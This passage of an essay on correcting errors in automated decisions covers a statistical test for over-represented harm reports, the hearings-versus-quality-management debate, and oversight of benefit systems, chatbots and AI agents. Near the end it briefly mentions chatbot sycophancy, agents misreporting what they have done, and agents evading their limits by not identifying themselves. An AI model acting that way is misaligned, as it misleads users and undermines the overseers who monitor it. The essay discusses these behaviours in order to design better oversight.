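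Two American databases show why the second part matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from looking at them together. By contrast, the officials who run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System watch for side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several real ones this way.

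*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) provides a statistical test for finding groups that a system harms more often than expected. The test compares a group's share of the reports of harm with its share of everyone the system affects. If 10 percent of loan applicants are under 25 but they send 17.5 percent of the reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

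This doesn't yet prove that the system harms them more often, because they may simply be quicker to complain. The test therefore needs an assumption about reporting:

*relative risk ≥ over-representation / reporting advantage*

The relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The reporting advantage is the number of reports the group sends per harm divided by the average number per harm. If the reporting advantage of young applicants is at most 1.25, they suffer harm at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average applicant.

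Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator who repeats an ordinary significance test after each one will eventually raise a false alarm. One version of the test avoids this by treating the reports as a series of bets. Each group starts with a score of 1, which changes with every report:

*new score = old score × (1 + λ × (x − threshold share))*

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ, which the program adjusts as it goes, sets how much each report changes the score. Suppose the administrator wants to detect over-representation above 1.75, so the threshold share for young applicants is 17.5 percent. With λ at 0.5, a report from a young applicant multiplies the score by about 1.41, and any other report multiplies it by about 0.91. If young applicants send exactly 17.5 percent of the reports, the gains and losses balance on average, and the score is unlikely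 ever to grow large.

With 20 groups and an accepted 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm, the alarm goes off at a score of 20 / 0.05 = 400. If young applicants send 30 percent of the reports, the alarm goes off after about 150 reports.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on old reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports. The betting version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were the worst-affected group. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and some of the reports came from doctors and manufacturers who, unlike chatbot users, had to send them.

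The reporting advantage is the weakest part of the method, because it can't be estimated from the reports alone. If young applicants send 1.75 times as many reports for each harm, their over-representation is not evidence that they face extra risk. Missing a group that does face extra risk may be a worse mistake. A group that suffers twice the average harm but reports it half as often will appear in the reports at the normal rate.

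A random audit can supply the missing figure. Suppose auditors find that 6 percent of all wrong refusals led to a report, compared with 9 percent of those affecting young applicants. If false reports are rare, the reporting advantage is about 1.5, and the estimated relative risk falls from 1.4 to about 1.17. The calculation also requires each group's share of all applicants, which a charity may be unable to find out without the bank's help.

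Campaigns can also distort the reports, as when crowds post bad reviews of a product they have never used. Even good evidence may not lead to a fix. Volunteers used a Mozilla browser extension to report YouTube recommendations they regretted. Their reports showed that the problem was worst for people who did not speak English, but YouTube never said whether it had changed its algorithm in response.

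### Individual hearings or better management

American lawyers have debated since the 1970s whether fair treatment depends more on giving each person a hearing or on running a system that makes few mistakes. The debate was about human officials and judges, but the same question arises when software makes the decisions.

The case for hearings is strongest when a mistake does immediate harm. In 1970 the Supreme Court considered whether New York could stop someone's welfare payments before holding a full hearing. The ruling, reproduced in Constitutional Law Reporter's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (2015), quotes a lower court's point that a welfare recipient is by definition "destitute, without funds or assets". Such a person can't buy food with back payments that arrive months later, so the Court required the hearing to come first.

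The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, took up Jerry Mashaw's argument that hearings alone would not make decisions accurate. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) describes active management of the caseload as the management side of due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* argues that if an agency makes mistakes on a large scale, appeals that correct them one case at a time will leave many undetected.

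Mashaw (1980), in *How Much of What Quality?*, later considered how much better quality control would be worth in Social Security disability cases. He thought it too simple to value accuracy by the size of the claims, because a benefit payment moves money from taxpayers to a claimant without using it up. An average claim was worth about $30,000 and cost less than $500 to decide, so on that calculation a 1 percent gain in accuracy would be worth $300 a claim and would justify spending 60 percent more. In his view, the harm from an error depends on how far the claimant is from the legal threshold. Refusing someone with a devastating illness does great harm, while a wrong decision in a borderline case does little and is hard to recognise as wrong.

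This led Mashaw to support reviews that concentrated on clear errors, although the same approach later achieved little at the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

Mashaw also conceded that hearings had value. Since most cases that reached a judge were close, he thought hearings served less to find the correct answer than to make the result legitimate. A personal decision by an independent judge was well suited to that purpose.

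A stronger argument for individual rights is that a lower error rate is no remedy for people whose cases are still decided wrongly. If an agency reduces its wrong refusals from 800 to 400, those 400 people still don't have the money they are owed, and the lower number gives them no way to get it. Managers may also prefer a flattering error rate to an accurate one, and a right of appeal doesn't depend on their goodwill.

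Ames and colleagues propose a hybrid that takes account of both arguments. It combines outside intervention, oversight by the people affected and internal management, which can make up for one another's weaknesses. Managers can search a whole caseload for common causes, but they may not want to publish what they find. Courts can force an agency to act, but they mostly see cases that somebody appealed. Claimants and their advocates know facts that are missing from the files, but they can't see the whole caseload.

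The newest version of this idea concerns ordinary civil courts, where banks and landlords with lawyers now mostly face people without them. In *The New Due Process*, Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) propose keeping the right to be heard, but also requiring judges to draw out the relevant facts themselves and courts to monitor and reduce their own errors. They find some support in *Turner v. Rogers*, a 2011 case about a father jailed for unpaid child support. The Supreme Court held that he had no automatic right to a lawyer, but that the state had to provide other safeguards. In a related article, Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer (2026) warn that some management methods may violate due process, while others may be constitutionally required.

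When software makes the decisions, managers can test and change it freely because it has no independence to protect. Reviewing human judges is harder. Ho and colleagues caution that reviewers must respect judges' independence, and Mashaw thought the Social Security judges were too powerful for intensive review.

But software also makes individual hearings more important. Mashaw considered a grid that would decide disability claims by age, education, work experience and remaining physical capacity. It would be very consistent, but a claim might depend on whether someone was 44 or 45. A model can be just as rigid in ways that are harder to see, and a claimant who doesn't fit its categories needs to reach a person who can make an exception.

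### What to do with appeal results

In December 2021, ACUS adopted a recommendation based on the report by Ho and colleagues. It advises agencies to study the decisions of appeal bodies and courts when assessing their own work, but not to rely on those decisions alone to set or measure quality, because appealed cases may not be representative. It also suggests combining several methods, such as random samples, targeted reviews and automated tools.

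Appeal results are useful mainly for finding the causes of errors. Agencies can look for the issues, facts or decision-makers that produce an unusual number of appeals and remands, then review those cases more closely. They are unlikely to learn much if they only correct one file at a time. According to Ho and colleagues, the Social Security Administration had found by the early 2000s that courts kept sending cases back for largely the same reasons, and that these remands had hardly changed how its judges decided cases. One of its hearing offices now circulates regular summaries of court rulings, and many staff members there said the summaries had improved their decisions.

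The recommendation is much weaker on correcting the errors that reviewers find. It states that quality assurance systems are not primarily meant to correct individual cases, and that people cannot use them to challenge a decision. Agencies need only consider whether to report the problems that reviewers find to officials who can change decisions. An agency could follow this advice completely, find a wrong refusal in its sample and never tell the person it refused.

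### Three settings, three mixtures

A full right of appeal suits benefit decisions. People usually notice when a payment stops, each decision has a file and a legal standard, and a mistake can cost someone their home. Payments should continue until a human has heard the appeal, for the reason the Supreme Court gave in 1970. The agency should also audit random samples of approvals and refusals, reopen every case the auditors find was decided wrongly, and look for causes the errors share.

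Looking for shared causes could correct more errors than the other two steps. In the example with 10,000 refusals, appeals corrected 120 of about 800 errors, and reopening the audited cases would bring the total corrected to 188. Suppose 32 of the 80 errors found in the audit had the same cause, which suggests that about 320 of the 800 did. If the agency finds and corrects those, the total rises to about 430, more than half of all the errors.

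A general chatbot usually makes no decisions that users could appeal, and users often can't tell that an answer is wrong. The company therefore has to rely mainly on automated review, monitoring and small random samples that people check separately for each major use. It should still offer appeals for the few decisions it makes about individuals, such as closing an account.

Users' reports can help a lot if the company analyses them together. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI acted quickly on ChatGPT's sycophancy in April 2025 partly because funny and alarming examples spread on social media. A fault that affects few people or is dull to read about may never get such attention. A company can also link reports to its own records, which users can't do. For example, comparing complaints by server type might have exposed Anthropic's 2025 routing fault much sooner.

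Agents that act without a user watching need the most systematic checking, because the people they harm may have no connection with the company. The volunteer who moderated DSEwiki could not tell whose agents were posting there, so a right of appeal would have been useless. Companies should hold irreversible actions for review, use monitors that follow whole sessions and can pause them, and search stored logs on a schedule. Random audits will rarely catch a break-in, but they can measure more common faults, such as agents misreporting what they have done.

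Complaints can still help if outsiders know where to send them. Companies could have their agents identify themselves to the websites they visit and give a contact address where staff read messages promptly. An agent evading its limits might leave this out, so the company would still need its own checks. But a single message from the wiki's moderator in early June 2026, about two weeks before the busiest period of posting began, could have led OpenAI to search its logs for every agent that had visited the site.
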